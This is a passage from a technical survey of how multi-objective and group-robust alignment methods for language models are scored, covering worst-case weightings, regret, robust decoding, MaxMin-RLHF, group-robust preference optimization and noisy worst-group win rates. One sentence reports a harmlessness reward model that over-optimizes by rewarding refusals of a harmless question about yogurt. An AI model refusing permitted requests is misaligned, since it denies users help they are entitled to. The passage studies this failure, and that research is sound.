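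The usual remedy is to put the rewards on a common scale. In its tests on the UltraFeedback dataset, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* normalizes each reward using its mean and standard deviation on the training data, which consists of the reference model's own responses. A score of zero is then typical for the reference model, and the worst objective is the one on which a policy has gained least, or lost most, relative to that. Tu and colleagues have one judge model score both objectives from 0 to 1. Both conventions are reasonable, but the worst objective can depend on which one is used, so a worst-case score means little unless the paper also reports how it scaled the rewards.

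### Maximum regret

Another approach measures what a user loses by not having the policy that would suit her best. A policy's maximum regret is the largest such loss at any weighting:

max over w of [ (max over π′ of J_w(π′)) − J_w(π) ]

Adding a constant to an objective raises both terms in the brackets equally, so the constant cancels and the last column of the table needs only one set of numbers.

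For a fixed policy, maximum regret also occurs at a corner of the simplex. The best achievable return is the maximum of several linear functions of w, so it is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting the policy's own return, which is linear in w. A tester therefore needs only to compare the policy's score on each objective with the best achievable score on that objective. A has zero regret for users who want only helpfulness and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for those who want only harmlessness. B has a regret of 0.3 for both.

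Maximum regret still depends on the units of each reward. If a developer multiplies every harmlessness score by 0.4, users can adjust their weights to keep all their choices the same. But A's maximum regret falls to 0.28 while B's remains 0.3, so A now looks safer than B.

Regret also depends on which policies are available for comparison. Suppose someone trains a new policy with rewards of (1.4, 0). B's maximum regret rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while A's stays at 0.7, so A now has the lower maximum regret although neither policy has changed. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes more generally that a regret bound for one set of feasible options does not usually carry over to another. The set of available language models keeps growing as training methods improve, so anyone reporting regret needs to list the models compared.

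### Scores for steerable policies

A steerable policy's return need not be lowest at a corner, so testers have to measure it across a grid of weightings. Lee and colleagues report two figures from such a grid. The minimum weighted return is the lowest return at any weighting in the grid, and the preference gap is the highest return minus the lowest.

A model can have a small gap, and so seem fair, while ignoring the weighting. If policy B's steering setting has no effect, B returns 0.6 at every weighting, so its gap is zero. A policy that steers perfectly between C, B and A returns 0.9 at either end and 0.6 in the middle, so its gap is 0.3. The perfect policy has the larger gap even though it is at least as good for every user. Lee and colleagues therefore advise reading the gap together with the minimum return and the full set of trade-offs. The gap also depends on where each reward's zero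 is set. For example, adding 0.5 to the harmlessness reward raises B's gap from 0 to 0.5.

In this example, the minimum weighted return doesn't distinguish the two policies either, since it is 0.6 for both. The minimax theorem explains this tie. If the achievable average rewards form a convex set, the lowest return of a perfectly steerable policy equals the highest worst-case score of any fixed policy, because there is a weighting at which no policy can exceed that score. Maximum regret does distinguish the two policies, since it is 0 for perfect steering and 0.3 for B.

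Real models fall well short of perfect steering, so the minimum return can still show which training method works better. The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five training runs of LLaMA-2-7B. The last column is the sum of the other two. Rewarded Soups trains one expert model per objective and blends their parameters. Bone Soups blends experts that were each trained on an uneven mix of objectives.

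| Method | Minimum weighted return | Preference gap | Return at the best-served weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.161 | 1.921 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 2.003 | 2.410 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 1.245 | 1.560 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 2.032 | 2.325 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | 2.162 | 2.186 |

Panacea's gap is almost as small as MAESTRO's, but mainly because its best-served users get lower returns than those of any other method. MAESTRO's gap is small partly because its minimum return is high, but also because its best-served users do worse than those of every other method except Panacea. Lower returns for the best-served users look like a worthwhile tradeoff here, since MAESTRO also had the highest average return over the grid, at 1.32 compared with 1.12 for Bone Soups.

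### Averages of minimums and minimums of averages

All the scores so far average each objective's reward over many responses and then take the lowest average. A tester can instead take the lowest reward within each response and average those. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, one with rewards (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). The average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), so the first method gives 0.5. The second gives 0 because the lowest reward in each response is 0.

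The average of the minimums can never exceed the minimum of the averages, and in practice it can be substantially lower. Tu and colleagues tested a model on 406 turns of emotional-support conversations, scoring it for progress on the person's problem and for warmth. Before training, it averaged 0.53 for progress and 0.47 for warmth, so the minimum of the averages was 0.47. The average of the minimums was 0.37, because many replies were strong on one quality and weak on the other. After training, the minimum of the averages was 0.71 and the average of the minimums was 0.64. The same Llama-3.1-8B judge chose the training pairs and produced these scores, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

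The two calculations describe different users. If a person has a fixed weighting and judges a model by its average performance, her score is never below the minimum of the averages. In the first example, someone who wants only helpfulness gets 0.5 on average. She would get the average of the minimums only if her weighting changed with every response, putting all the weight on the objective that response served worst. Nobody behaves like that, but the average of the minimums is useful for people who need each answer to be acceptable on every objective, like the threshold users described earlier. The policy that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) never gives them an acceptable answer, because each response scores 0 on one objective.

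*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* uses an intermediate version as a baseline, training a model on the objective with the lowest average score across several responses to the same prompt. That lowest average is 0.5 if the (1, 0) and (0, 1) responses answer the same prompt. It is 0 if they answer two different prompts and each prompt always gets the same kind of response.

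### Robust Multi-Objective Decoding

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding, the algorithm in that paper, treats each step of text generation as a game between a policy π, which chooses the next block of text, and an opponent, which chooses the weights:

max over π, min over w of λ · Σ w_g V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here V_g(π) is the expected final reward on objective g when π generates the next block and the reference model generates the rest. λ sets how much reward matters relative to staying close to the reference model.

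By the minimax theorem, the algorithm can solve for the weights first. For any given weights, the best policy gives each candidate block z a probability proportional to π_ref(z) · exp(λ Σ w_g V_g(z)). Substituting this into the game leaves a problem in the weights alone, which is to minimize

log E[exp(λ Σ w_g V_g(z))], with z drawn from the reference model

This function is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected reward, and any objective with zero weight has an expected reward at least as high. The weights concentrate on the worst objective when λ is large and stay closer to equal when it is small.

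The practical version approximates this solution in four steps:

1. The reference model proposes 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each.
2. A smaller network, trained on the final rewards of the reference model's responses, predicts each candidate's eventual reward on every objective.
3. The algorithm starts from equal weights and adjusts them repeatedly towards the weighting with the lowest value.
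4. It appends the candidate with the highest weighted prediction and returns to the first step.

For example, suppose there are only two candidates, with predicted rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness of (0.85, 0.45) and (0.6, 0.6). With equal weights, the first scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.6. But both candidates score at least as high on helpfulness as on harmlessness, so the exact worst-case weighting puts all the weight on harmlessness, and the algorithm picks the second.

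#### The worst-case win rate

The paper's main test is a worst-case win rate. For each prompt, it takes the lowest reward of the method's response and the lowest reward of the reference model's response, and counts a win if the first is strictly higher:

min over g of r_g(x, y) > min over g of r_g(x, y_ref)

The lowest rewards of two responses may come from different objectives, so this measure also has the problem of arbitrary zeros. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked about the ugliest part of its body. Its response under equal weights scored 1.883 for harmlessness and −0.346 for helpfulness, while the robust response scored 1.414 and 1.148, so the robust response has the higher minimum. If the harmlessness model scored every response 2 points lower, the equal-weights response would have the higher minimum, at −0.346 against −0.586.

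In the paper, GPT-4o also scored the responses for harmlessness and helpfulness, using a separate prompt for each and scales up to 10. All methods in the table use gemma-2-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model. The best-of-16 methods generate 16 complete responses and keep one.

| Method | Worst-case win rate, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Robust Multi-Objective Decoding | 59.1% |
| Best of 16 by helpfulness reward alone | 58.5% |
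| Model trained to imitate the robust responses | 57.9% |
| Block-by-block choice with equal weights | 57.6% |
| Best of 16 by equal weights | 57.0% |
| Best of 16 by lowest reward | 52.6% |
| Best of 16 by harmlessness reward alone | 51.1% |

The robust method's lead over equal weights is 1.5 percentage points, which is well within sampling error. GPT-4o judged responses to 1,024 prompts, so each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, and the difference between two independent rates has a margin of about 4. Both methods answered the same prompts, which can make the comparison more precise, but the lead would be statistically significant only if exactly one of them won on fewer than about 60 prompts. That is unlikely when each writes its own response. Ties don't count as wins, so a copy of the reference model would score below 50% whenever ties occurred.

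In the lower rows, choosing the response with the highest minimum reward, the most direct way to pursue a worst-case score, did worse under GPT-4o than choosing by helpfulness alone. The paper attributes this to over-optimization of the harmlessness reward model, which Lee and colleagues found rewarded refusals to explain the benefits of yogurt. A worst-case rule is especially exposed to such faults because a response's score depends only on the reward model that rates it lowest, so the other models' scores can't offset that model's mistakes.

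The robust method had a clearer advantage when responses were scored with the original reward models, with an average lowest reward of 1.27 against 1.12 for equal weights. It also beat equal weights throughout another test with up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, but both methods' worst-case rewards fell as the number of values grew. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because adding an objective cannot raise a response's minimum reward. Worst-case scores for two objectives are therefore not comparable with those for ten.

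### Worst cases over preference probabilities

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* takes the worst case over preference probabilities instead of weightings. An opponent may move the probability for each pair of responses from its estimate p* to another value p, as long as the total change over all pairs for a prompt stays within a budget ρ:

Σ over pairs of [ p log(p / p*) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − p*)) ] ≤ ρ

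The opponent chooses both the preference weighting and the competing policy. Training maximises the policy's win rate against the worst combination of the two, with the usual penalties for deviating from the reference model.

An opponent needs little of the budget to overturn a narrow majority. Moving a 52/48 preference to an even split uses about 0.0008, while moving an 80/20 preference to an even split uses about 0.22. With a budget of 0.1, the opponent could reverse many narrow majorities but not the 80/20 one. The policy therefore learns not to rely much on responses that win by a narrow margin.

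*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses a different set, in which each pair's preference probability p may be wrong by up to ρ, independently of the others. If z is the strength of the policy's preference between two responses, the expected training loss is −p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z), which is linear in p with slope −z. An error of up to ρ can therefore raise the loss by at most ρ|z|, and the robust loss is the ordinary loss plus ρ times the average of |z|. Minimizing it penalizes strong preferences. This set is more pessimistic than a shared budget in one respect, because every pair can have the full error at once.

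Two of the experiments in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* involve language models. In one, Flan-T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters, generated eight continuations for each of 8,000 film-review prompts. One simulated group of annotators preferred detailed text, another preferred concise text, and a third preferred balanced text. Training used an equal mix of the groups, and testing used 600 other mixes within a set distance of it. One group's share could reach about 49% in the narrowest set of mixes and about 82% in the widest. In every setting, the robust policy was preferred to a non-robust one under at least 77% of the mixes. This percentage doesn't show how well the robust policy did on the worst mix.

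The other experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts, and three language models not used in training judged the results. The robust policy won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of the six combinations of judge and budget, and tied in the sixth. These results are evidence that the policy can withstand some change in preferences, but the judges were not chosen to be the ones that would score it lowest.

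### Are worst-case scores too pessimistic?

The main objection to worst-case scores over the whole simplex is that using them can make real users worse off to guard against weightings that perhaps no one has. Policy E = (0.85, 0.45), from the earlier example of a user with a minimum requirement, has a worst-case score of 0.45, while B has 0.6, so the worst-case rule selects B. But B is better than E only when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.375. If no real user has a weight that low, choosing B makes everyone worse off.

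The tabular experiments in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* measured a drawback of this kind. They used 60 artificial prompts with three possible responses each and no language model. When the opponent's budget was the same in training and testing, the robust policy had a higher worst-case win rate than the non-robust one on all 60 prompts. But a policy trained for large shifts, with a budget of 0.4, did worse on average than the non-robust policy when tested on small shifts, with a budget of 0.05 or 0.1. At 0.05, it did not beat the non-robust policy on any prompt.

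The worst-case rule involves less of a trade-off when raising the weakest objective also raises the others. On UltraFeedback without the safety objective, where the remaining objectives largely agree, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding scored higher than equal weights on every objective, including those it wasn't prioritizing.

The standard reply to the complaint is to restrict the weightings to a plausible set. If weights on helpfulness run from 0.4 to 0.8, E's worst-case score is 0.61 and B's is 0.60, so E ranks higher. For a fixed policy, the worst-case score is still easy to calculate because it occurs at one end of the range. But the ranking depends on the limits chosen. If the lower limit is 0.3, E's worst-case score falls to 0.57 and B ranks higher again.

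A softer restriction lets the weights go anywhere but charges for distance from a starting point. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, apply this to a user who has stated her weights. As the model writes, their method estimates how much reward R_k each objective has accumulated so far, and sets the new weights by

w_k ∝ w_k(initial) · exp(−R_k / τ)

Suppose a user starts with equal weights, and the text so far has scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The weight on harmlessness rises to only 0.52 with τ = 10, to 0.67 with τ = 1, and to more than 0.99 with τ = 0.1, which is nearly the full worst case. An objective with a small initial weight gains less. If the user had put only 0.1 on harmlessness, τ = 1 would raise it to 0.18.

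Luo and colleagues tested the method on 945 queries with four stated preferences each, and GPT-4o scored every response from 1 to 5 on each preference. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest score for each response averaged 3.22, compared with 2.96 when the model simply received the preferences in its prompt. Raising the lowest scores did not reduce the overall average, which rose from 3.97 to 4.08. The full method also strengthens the model's response to the stated preferences in other ways, so the weight adjustment may not account for all of the improvement.

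Another compromise keeps every weighting but relaxes the minimum. Tu and colleagues place it at one end of a family of averages,

M_p(a, b) = ((aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

where p = 1 is the ordinary average and the result approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. E scores 0.65 on the ordinary average, 0.62 on the geometric mean (the limit as p approaches 0), 0.59 on the harmonic mean (p = −1) and 0.45 on the minimum. B scores 0.6 on all of them, so the preferred policy changes between the geometric and harmonic means. Choosing p is as much a judgement as choosing a range of weights, and it is harder to explain, since a range at least says which users it covers.

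If a developer has evidence about people's actual weightings, restricting the set is therefore the better answer to the objection that worst-case scores are too pessimistic. Without such evidence, a narrow set can exclude the users a robustness test should find. Publishing a fixed policy's average reward on each objective avoids part of this problem, because readers can then calculate the worst case over any range of weightings they consider plausible.

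It also matters who supplied the comparisons. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* suggests that experts or users choose the budget ρ, or that developers derive it from the number of comparisons collected, so that the set contains every statistically plausible combination of probabilities. A budget derived from sample size shrinks as the data grow, but it allows only for chance variation among the kinds of people who supplied the comparisons. More comparisons from the same kinds of people would shrink it further without adding any information about those who never took part.

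## Worst-group win rates

A developer who worries about leaving people out can list the groups that a model should serve and measure each one separately. The worst-group win rate is the lowest win rate in any group on the list:

min over g of E[P(group g's judge prefers y to y₀ | x)]

A worst-group win rate compares the model's response y to prompt x with an opponent's response y₀, and reports the model's lowest win rate across user groups. A model that wins 62% of comparisons among younger users and 51% among older ones scores 51%. The worst-case win rate over objectives, described above, can compare one response's helpfulness with the other's harmlessness. A worst-group win rate avoids this because each group's judge compares both responses by a single standard, and adding a constant to all of that judge's rewards doesn't change its choices.

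### What determines the score

A group's win rate is a weighted average of the win rates of its parts, so splitting a group can lower the true minimum win rate but cannot raise it. Suppose the model wins 54% of comparisons for 90% of older users and 24% for the rest. Treating these two parts as separate groups lowers the worst-group win rate from 51% to 24%, although the model is the same.

The opponent matters because a win rate measures improvement over another model rather than the quality of the answers. For example, on every prompt, one group might get a reward of 0.9 from both the evaluated model and the opponent, while another gets 0.3 from the evaluated model and 0.1 from the opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the win rate is 50% for the first group and 55% for the second, even though the first group gets better answers.

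Each group also needs its own judge, which may be members of the group, a reward model fitted to their comparisons, or a language model given a description of their preferences. Judging errors pull win rates towards 50%. If a judge picks the wrong response in 20% of comparisons, a true win rate of 65% becomes 59%, so a group may have the lowest win rate only because its judge is less accurate.

Finally, win rates may differ because groups ask about different things. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons on spreadsheet questions and 50% on medical ones, regardless of who asks. Its win rate is 52% for a group that asks 80% medical and 20% spreadsheet questions, and 58% for a group with the reverse mix, even if the two groups have identical preferences. Giving every group the same prompts removes this difference, but people may then judge answers to questions they rarely ask.

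### What averages hide

An average can completely hide a failure. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model reverses these rates. Their error measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for the two groups combined but 0.6 within each group. Similarly, a model that wins 80% of comparisons in one group and 20% in an equally large one averages 50%, so it appears to tie with its opponent.

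A tester can also average win rates in more than one way. Suppose a test has 900 comparisons from one group, 80 from another and 20 from a third, with win rates of 62%, 50% and 30%. The average over comparisons is 60.4%, the average over groups is 47.3%, and the worst-group win rate is 30%. Wu and Bodhwani argue that none of these is correct for every purpose and that developers should choose based on the claim they want to make. Another drawback of the average over groups is that it depends on how finely the tester divides people. If the tester splits the largest group into two halves with the same win rate, the average over groups rises to 51%.

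### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made an influential early attempt to raise the worst group's score. They show that a single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. If a majority prefers a simple answer 80% of the time, a minority prefers it 20% of the time, and the majority supplies ten times as much data, the reward model learns that the simple answer is preferred about 75% of the time. They also prove a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of a group's own best policy. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

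Their method has two stages. The first assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts her choices, refits each model to its group of annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle. The second trains the policy in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the policy to raise that reward. Which group is lowest may depend on each reward model's arbitrary zero point. The win rates used in the evaluation don't depend on these zero points.

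In the main experiments, GPT-4 acted as the annotators, following a written preference for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each of three pairs of groups with opposing preferences, P1 to P3. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B, using the same 50 prompts for every group. The ratios in the table are of group A users to group B users, so B is the minority in the last three rows.

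| Training | P1: A | P1: B | P2: A | P2: B | P3: A | P3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 52.1% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

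In P1, the minority's win rate is 60.0% with the max-min method and 45.1% with a single reward trained at 10:1. The worst-group win rate is 57.5% with the max-min method, where group A has the lower rate, and 45.1% with the single reward. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 15-point gap in P1 could be due to chance. The minority also gains at least 10 points in the other two pairs, and the average gain is about twice its standard error if the pairs are independent.

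Part of that gain may come from the data rather than the method. Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting their group reward models to an even mix of 60 users, which would make the 1:1 row the fairer comparison. Against that row, the worst-group win rate improves by only 5.5, 0.8 and 3.0 points. There is stronger evidence that a single reward model trained on unbalanced data fails minorities. On P1, the reward model predicted 70% of group B's choices at 1:1 but only 42% at 10:1, which is below chance.

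### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without separate reward models. Their method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons directly. The loss for group g is

L_g(π) = −E[log σ(β · h)]

where h measures how much more the policy has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Training looks for the policy whose highest group loss is smallest.

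The algorithm keeps a weight α_g for each group. At each step it draws a comparison, updates the weight of that comparison's group, and rescales all the weights to sum to one:

α_g ← α_g · exp(η · (N / N_g) · loss)

N is the total number of comparisons, N_g is the number from group g, and η is a step size. The algorithm then updates the policy on that comparison, in proportion to the group's weight. It draws small groups less often, and the factor N / N_g keeps this from reducing their influence. Small differences in loss add up over repeated updates, so if two equally large groups keep losses of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12 after updates equivalent to a total step size of 5 for each.

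The real-data experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a version of their robust method with a squared loss. Over five runs, their robust method had a lower worst-country loss than the standard method and ranked the chosen answers more accurately for the worst-served country. Neither result measures how often people in that country would prefer the model's responses.

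The two countries with the highest losses had low accuracy before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, they are Egypt and Japan, which supplied 570 and 712 of the roughly 2,500 examples. Neither group is small, so giving small groups more weight would not have singled them out. Similarly, in artificial tests with two equally large groups that had different preferences, weighting by group size changed nothing, while the robust method still reduced the higher loss. Ramesh and colleagues say their method offers little advantage when groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

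A group can have a high loss because its members disagree, even when the model fits their preferences as well as possible. If they split evenly between two responses, no policy can bring the group's expected logistic loss below 0.69, whereas the minimum for a 90/10 split is 0.33. Minimizing the highest loss can therefore prioritize a divided group even if little improvement is possible for it.

For developers who find the worst case too strict, Ramesh and colleagues propose minimizing a mixture:

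(1 − χ) · (weighted average of group losses) + χ · (highest group loss)

Suppose one policy has losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 for three groups, and another has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal group weights, the average losses are 0.57 and 0.63. The mixture favours the first policy if χ is below 0.25 and the second if χ is above 0.25. The paper leaves the choice of χ to future work.

### Small groups and overlapping groups

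Fitting a separate reward model to each group works poorly when a group supplies little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the max-min experiment on film reviews with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and found that a minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it approached parity with the majority. The paper's alternative learns a set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons and needs each group's own data only to learn how that group weights them.

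They also tested both methods on school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The majority wanted short, correct answers and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's win rates.

| Minority's share of the data | Separate reward models | Shared traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
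| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

Sharing helps while the minority's data are scarce and hurts once there are enough to train a separate model. The dip at 5% suggests that training runs vary considerably, so the crossover point is uncertain. All the win rates are far below those in Chakraborty and colleagues' table because the opponent here is a policy trained on the true rewards, which no method could be expected to beat. A 30% win rate against that opponent may indicate a better model than a 60% win rate against an untrained one.

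Other work changes how training combines the groups. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method that scores each answer relative to others generated at the same time. This method shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Robust Preference Optimization, but its "group" is a batch of answers. The personalized version compares each reward with the past rewards of users with similar preferences, so that the dominant preference doesn't set the standard for everyone. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports smaller gaps between groups after separating their rewards during training. *APPA* (2026) reports both the average and the minimum group score, which shows whether a method raised the minimum at the expense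 of other groups, but its minimum covers only the groups used in training.

The methods so far mostly treat groups as separate, but a user may be a woman, a parent and over 60. Giving each combination of K attributes its own group can require 2^K groups, most with little data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, handle the overlap by learning a probability distribution over responses for each listed group, then blending the distributions for all of a user's groups. They prove that no fixed distribution beats the blended policy by more than a small margin in any listed group. The bound on this margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so it is about ten times as large for a group with 1% of users as for the whole population.

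They also replace the win rate with a measure called distortion:

distortion for group g = (group's average benefit from its own best fixed distribution) / (its average benefit from the policy)

A distortion of 1 means that the policy does as well for the group as any single distribution could. Comparing the policy with the best possible result for each group avoids penalizing it because a group is hard to please. Distortion also accounts for how much people care, which a win rate doesn't. But a tester needs ratings to calculate it, since choices between pairs don't show how strong a preference is.

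Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and five groups based on age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each learner saw one simulated choice per person. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 for the group-based policy and 1.28 for a standard method that serves everyone alike, a difference of 0.20 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.25). Serving the four coffees at random in equal proportions gave 1.12, also better than the standard method. Training on the whole population raised the average benefit but lowered it for several groups.

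This is good evidence that group membership carried useful information about taste, but the experiment involved no language model, and the policy needs a user's groups as input when it serves her. In a similar test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The corresponding figures were 1.07 and 1.36.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Even if a model serves every group equally well, chance will make one group look worse than the others. Suppose ten groups each have a true win rate of 55%, and a tester collects 100 comparisons from each. The standard error of each observed rate is

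√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 points. The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the tester should expect a worst-group win rate of about 47%. There is a 76% chance that at least one group's observed rate will be below 50%, which would suggest that the model is worse than its opponent for that group.

With 1,000 comparisons per group, the standard error is 1.6 points, the expected minimum rises to 52.6%, and the chance that any group falls below 50% drops to under 1%. The table shows the expected minimum for different numbers of groups when every group's true win rate is 55%.

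| Number of groups | 100 comparisons per group | 1,000 comparisons per group | 1,000 comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.2% | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| 10 | 47.3% | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| 50 | 43.8% | 51.5% | 30% |

Dividing the same data into more groups lowers the apparent worst-group win rate from 53.7% to 30% (last column), even though the model performs equally well for everyone. Worst-group win rates are therefore not comparable between tests with different numbers of groups or different amounts of data per group.

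Noise also makes it hard to find a group that really is worse off. If one of the ten groups has a true win rate of 50% and the others 55%, it has the lowest observed rate only about a third of the time with 100 comparisons per group, and about 92% of the time with 1,000.

One remedy is to publish an interval for every group, widened to allow for the number of groups. For ten groups, 99.5% intervals keep the chance that any of them misses its true value to about 5%. The margin of error is 14 points with 100 comparisons per group and 4.4 points with 1,000. With 100 comparisons, an observed minimum of 47% would have an interval from 33% to 61%, which includes the true 55%. An ordinary 95% interval around only the lowest rate is misleading because the tester picked that group for its low result.

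A tester can also use partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average:

estimate = average + [t² / (t² + s²)] · (observed − average)

Here s is the standard error of the group's observed win rate, and t is the standard deviation of the true win rates across groups, which the tester estimates from the data. If both are 5 points and the overall average is 55%, a group with an observed rate of 47% gets an estimate of 51%. If the observed rates vary no more than chance would produce, the estimate of t is zero and every group's estimate is 55%.

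Wu and Bodhwani recommend pooling for sparse groups, provided that testers state their assumptions. But pooling can hide the groups the test is meant to find. Suppose t is still 5 points, and a small group has only 25 comparisons and a true win rate of 35%. Its standard error is about 10 points, so even if the observed rate is exactly 35%, pooling raises the estimate to 51%. Testers should therefore report the raw rate and the number of comparisons next to the pooled estimate.

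The third option is to collect fresh comparisons from whichever group came last. In the example with ten equal groups, the new data would average 55%, because the group's bad luck doesn't carry over. The fresh estimate is unbiased for that group, but another group may be the true worst, so it is safer to retest several of the lowest. As a related safeguard, Brodkey and colleagues use about 10% of the data to help choose their groups and exclude it from the main analysis. For their worst-group figures, they still average the highest distortion from each run, which tends to make every method look worse than it is.

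### Who belongs in a group

Testers can easily define demographic groups and use them to check whether a model neglects, say, older people. But people of the same age, gender and country can want very different things. Suppose individuals' win rates have a standard deviation of 20 points around an average of 55%, and demographic group explains 5% of the variance. The group averages then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With ten groups, the worst would average about 48%. The worst-served tenth of individuals would average about 20% if the rates are roughly normally distributed, a gap that more data per group would not close.

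Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and check a population, without assuming that everyone in a group shares one viewpoint. They also recommend including test questions on which groups agree, because a model that invents differences on those questions is reproducing stereotypes.

Another approach is to group people by the choices they make, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Its procedure sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds, but everyone in a group followed the same written preference, so real people would be harder to sort. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a classifier to split the training data into two groups whose rewards differ as much as possible, then penalizes that difference during training. The classifier groups conversations rather than people,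 but the same idea could reveal badly served users whom nobody thought to list. It would still be hard to say who those users are, because a cluster that predicts choices well may not match any recognizable group.

Defining groups by the communities people choose to join is a compromise. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests models on 6,919 Reddit communities, using votes on comments to measure preference. The best of 17 models picked a community's preferred answer from an average of four options 40% of the time, and models were less accurate for communities with fewer subscribers. A language model acting as judge may therefore be least reliable for the small groups that a worst-group score is meant to protect. The test has 12,149 questions, fewer than two per community on average, so the lowest-scoring community would almost certainly score zero. With so few questions per community,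 it is better to compare accuracy across community sizes, as Lin and Wei do.

These communities were also far from unanimous. The average entropy of their preferences, a measure of how evenly votes are spread, was 1.54 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally popular options. Some training methods erase this kind of disagreement. In the opinion-survey experiment, Ramesh and colleagues used each country's most popular answer as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one. If 45% of a country picks one answer and 35% another, training rewards the first answer and sometimes penalizes the second, and the model is scored as accurate for that country when it favors the first.

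A good score for a group therefore guarantees little to any particular member. A model can have a 60% win rate for a group while losing every comparison for 40% of its members. Brodkey and colleagues measure the disagreement within a group as the difference between the average benefit if each member received her favourite response and the highest average benefit that a single distribution over responses can give. Suppose half a group gets a benefit of 1 from a candid answer and 0 from a guarded one, and the other half the reverse. Members would average 1 if each got her favourite, but no single distribution averages more than 0.5, so the disagreement is 0.5. A policy that always gives this group the candid answer has a distortion of 1, the best score a fixed distribution can get, even though half the members receive no benefit.

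## Pareto fronts and hypervolume

A steerable policy or a collection of separate models offers many trade-offs between rewards. Researchers usually evaluate these trade-offs together by plotting them as a Pareto front and computing its hypervolume, the volume of reward space that the trade-offs dominate. Worst-case scores and worst-group win rates, by contrast, are based on one badly served user or group.

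### Tracing a front

To trace a front for two objectives, a tester first picks a list of weightings, often the eleven from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. For each weighting, she sets the model to it, generates answers to the test prompts, and scores every answer with both reward models. The two average rewards give one point on a graph whose axes are the objectives. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, average over 2,000 prompts for each point. The tester then discards any point that another point beats on both objectives, and the remaining points form the front.

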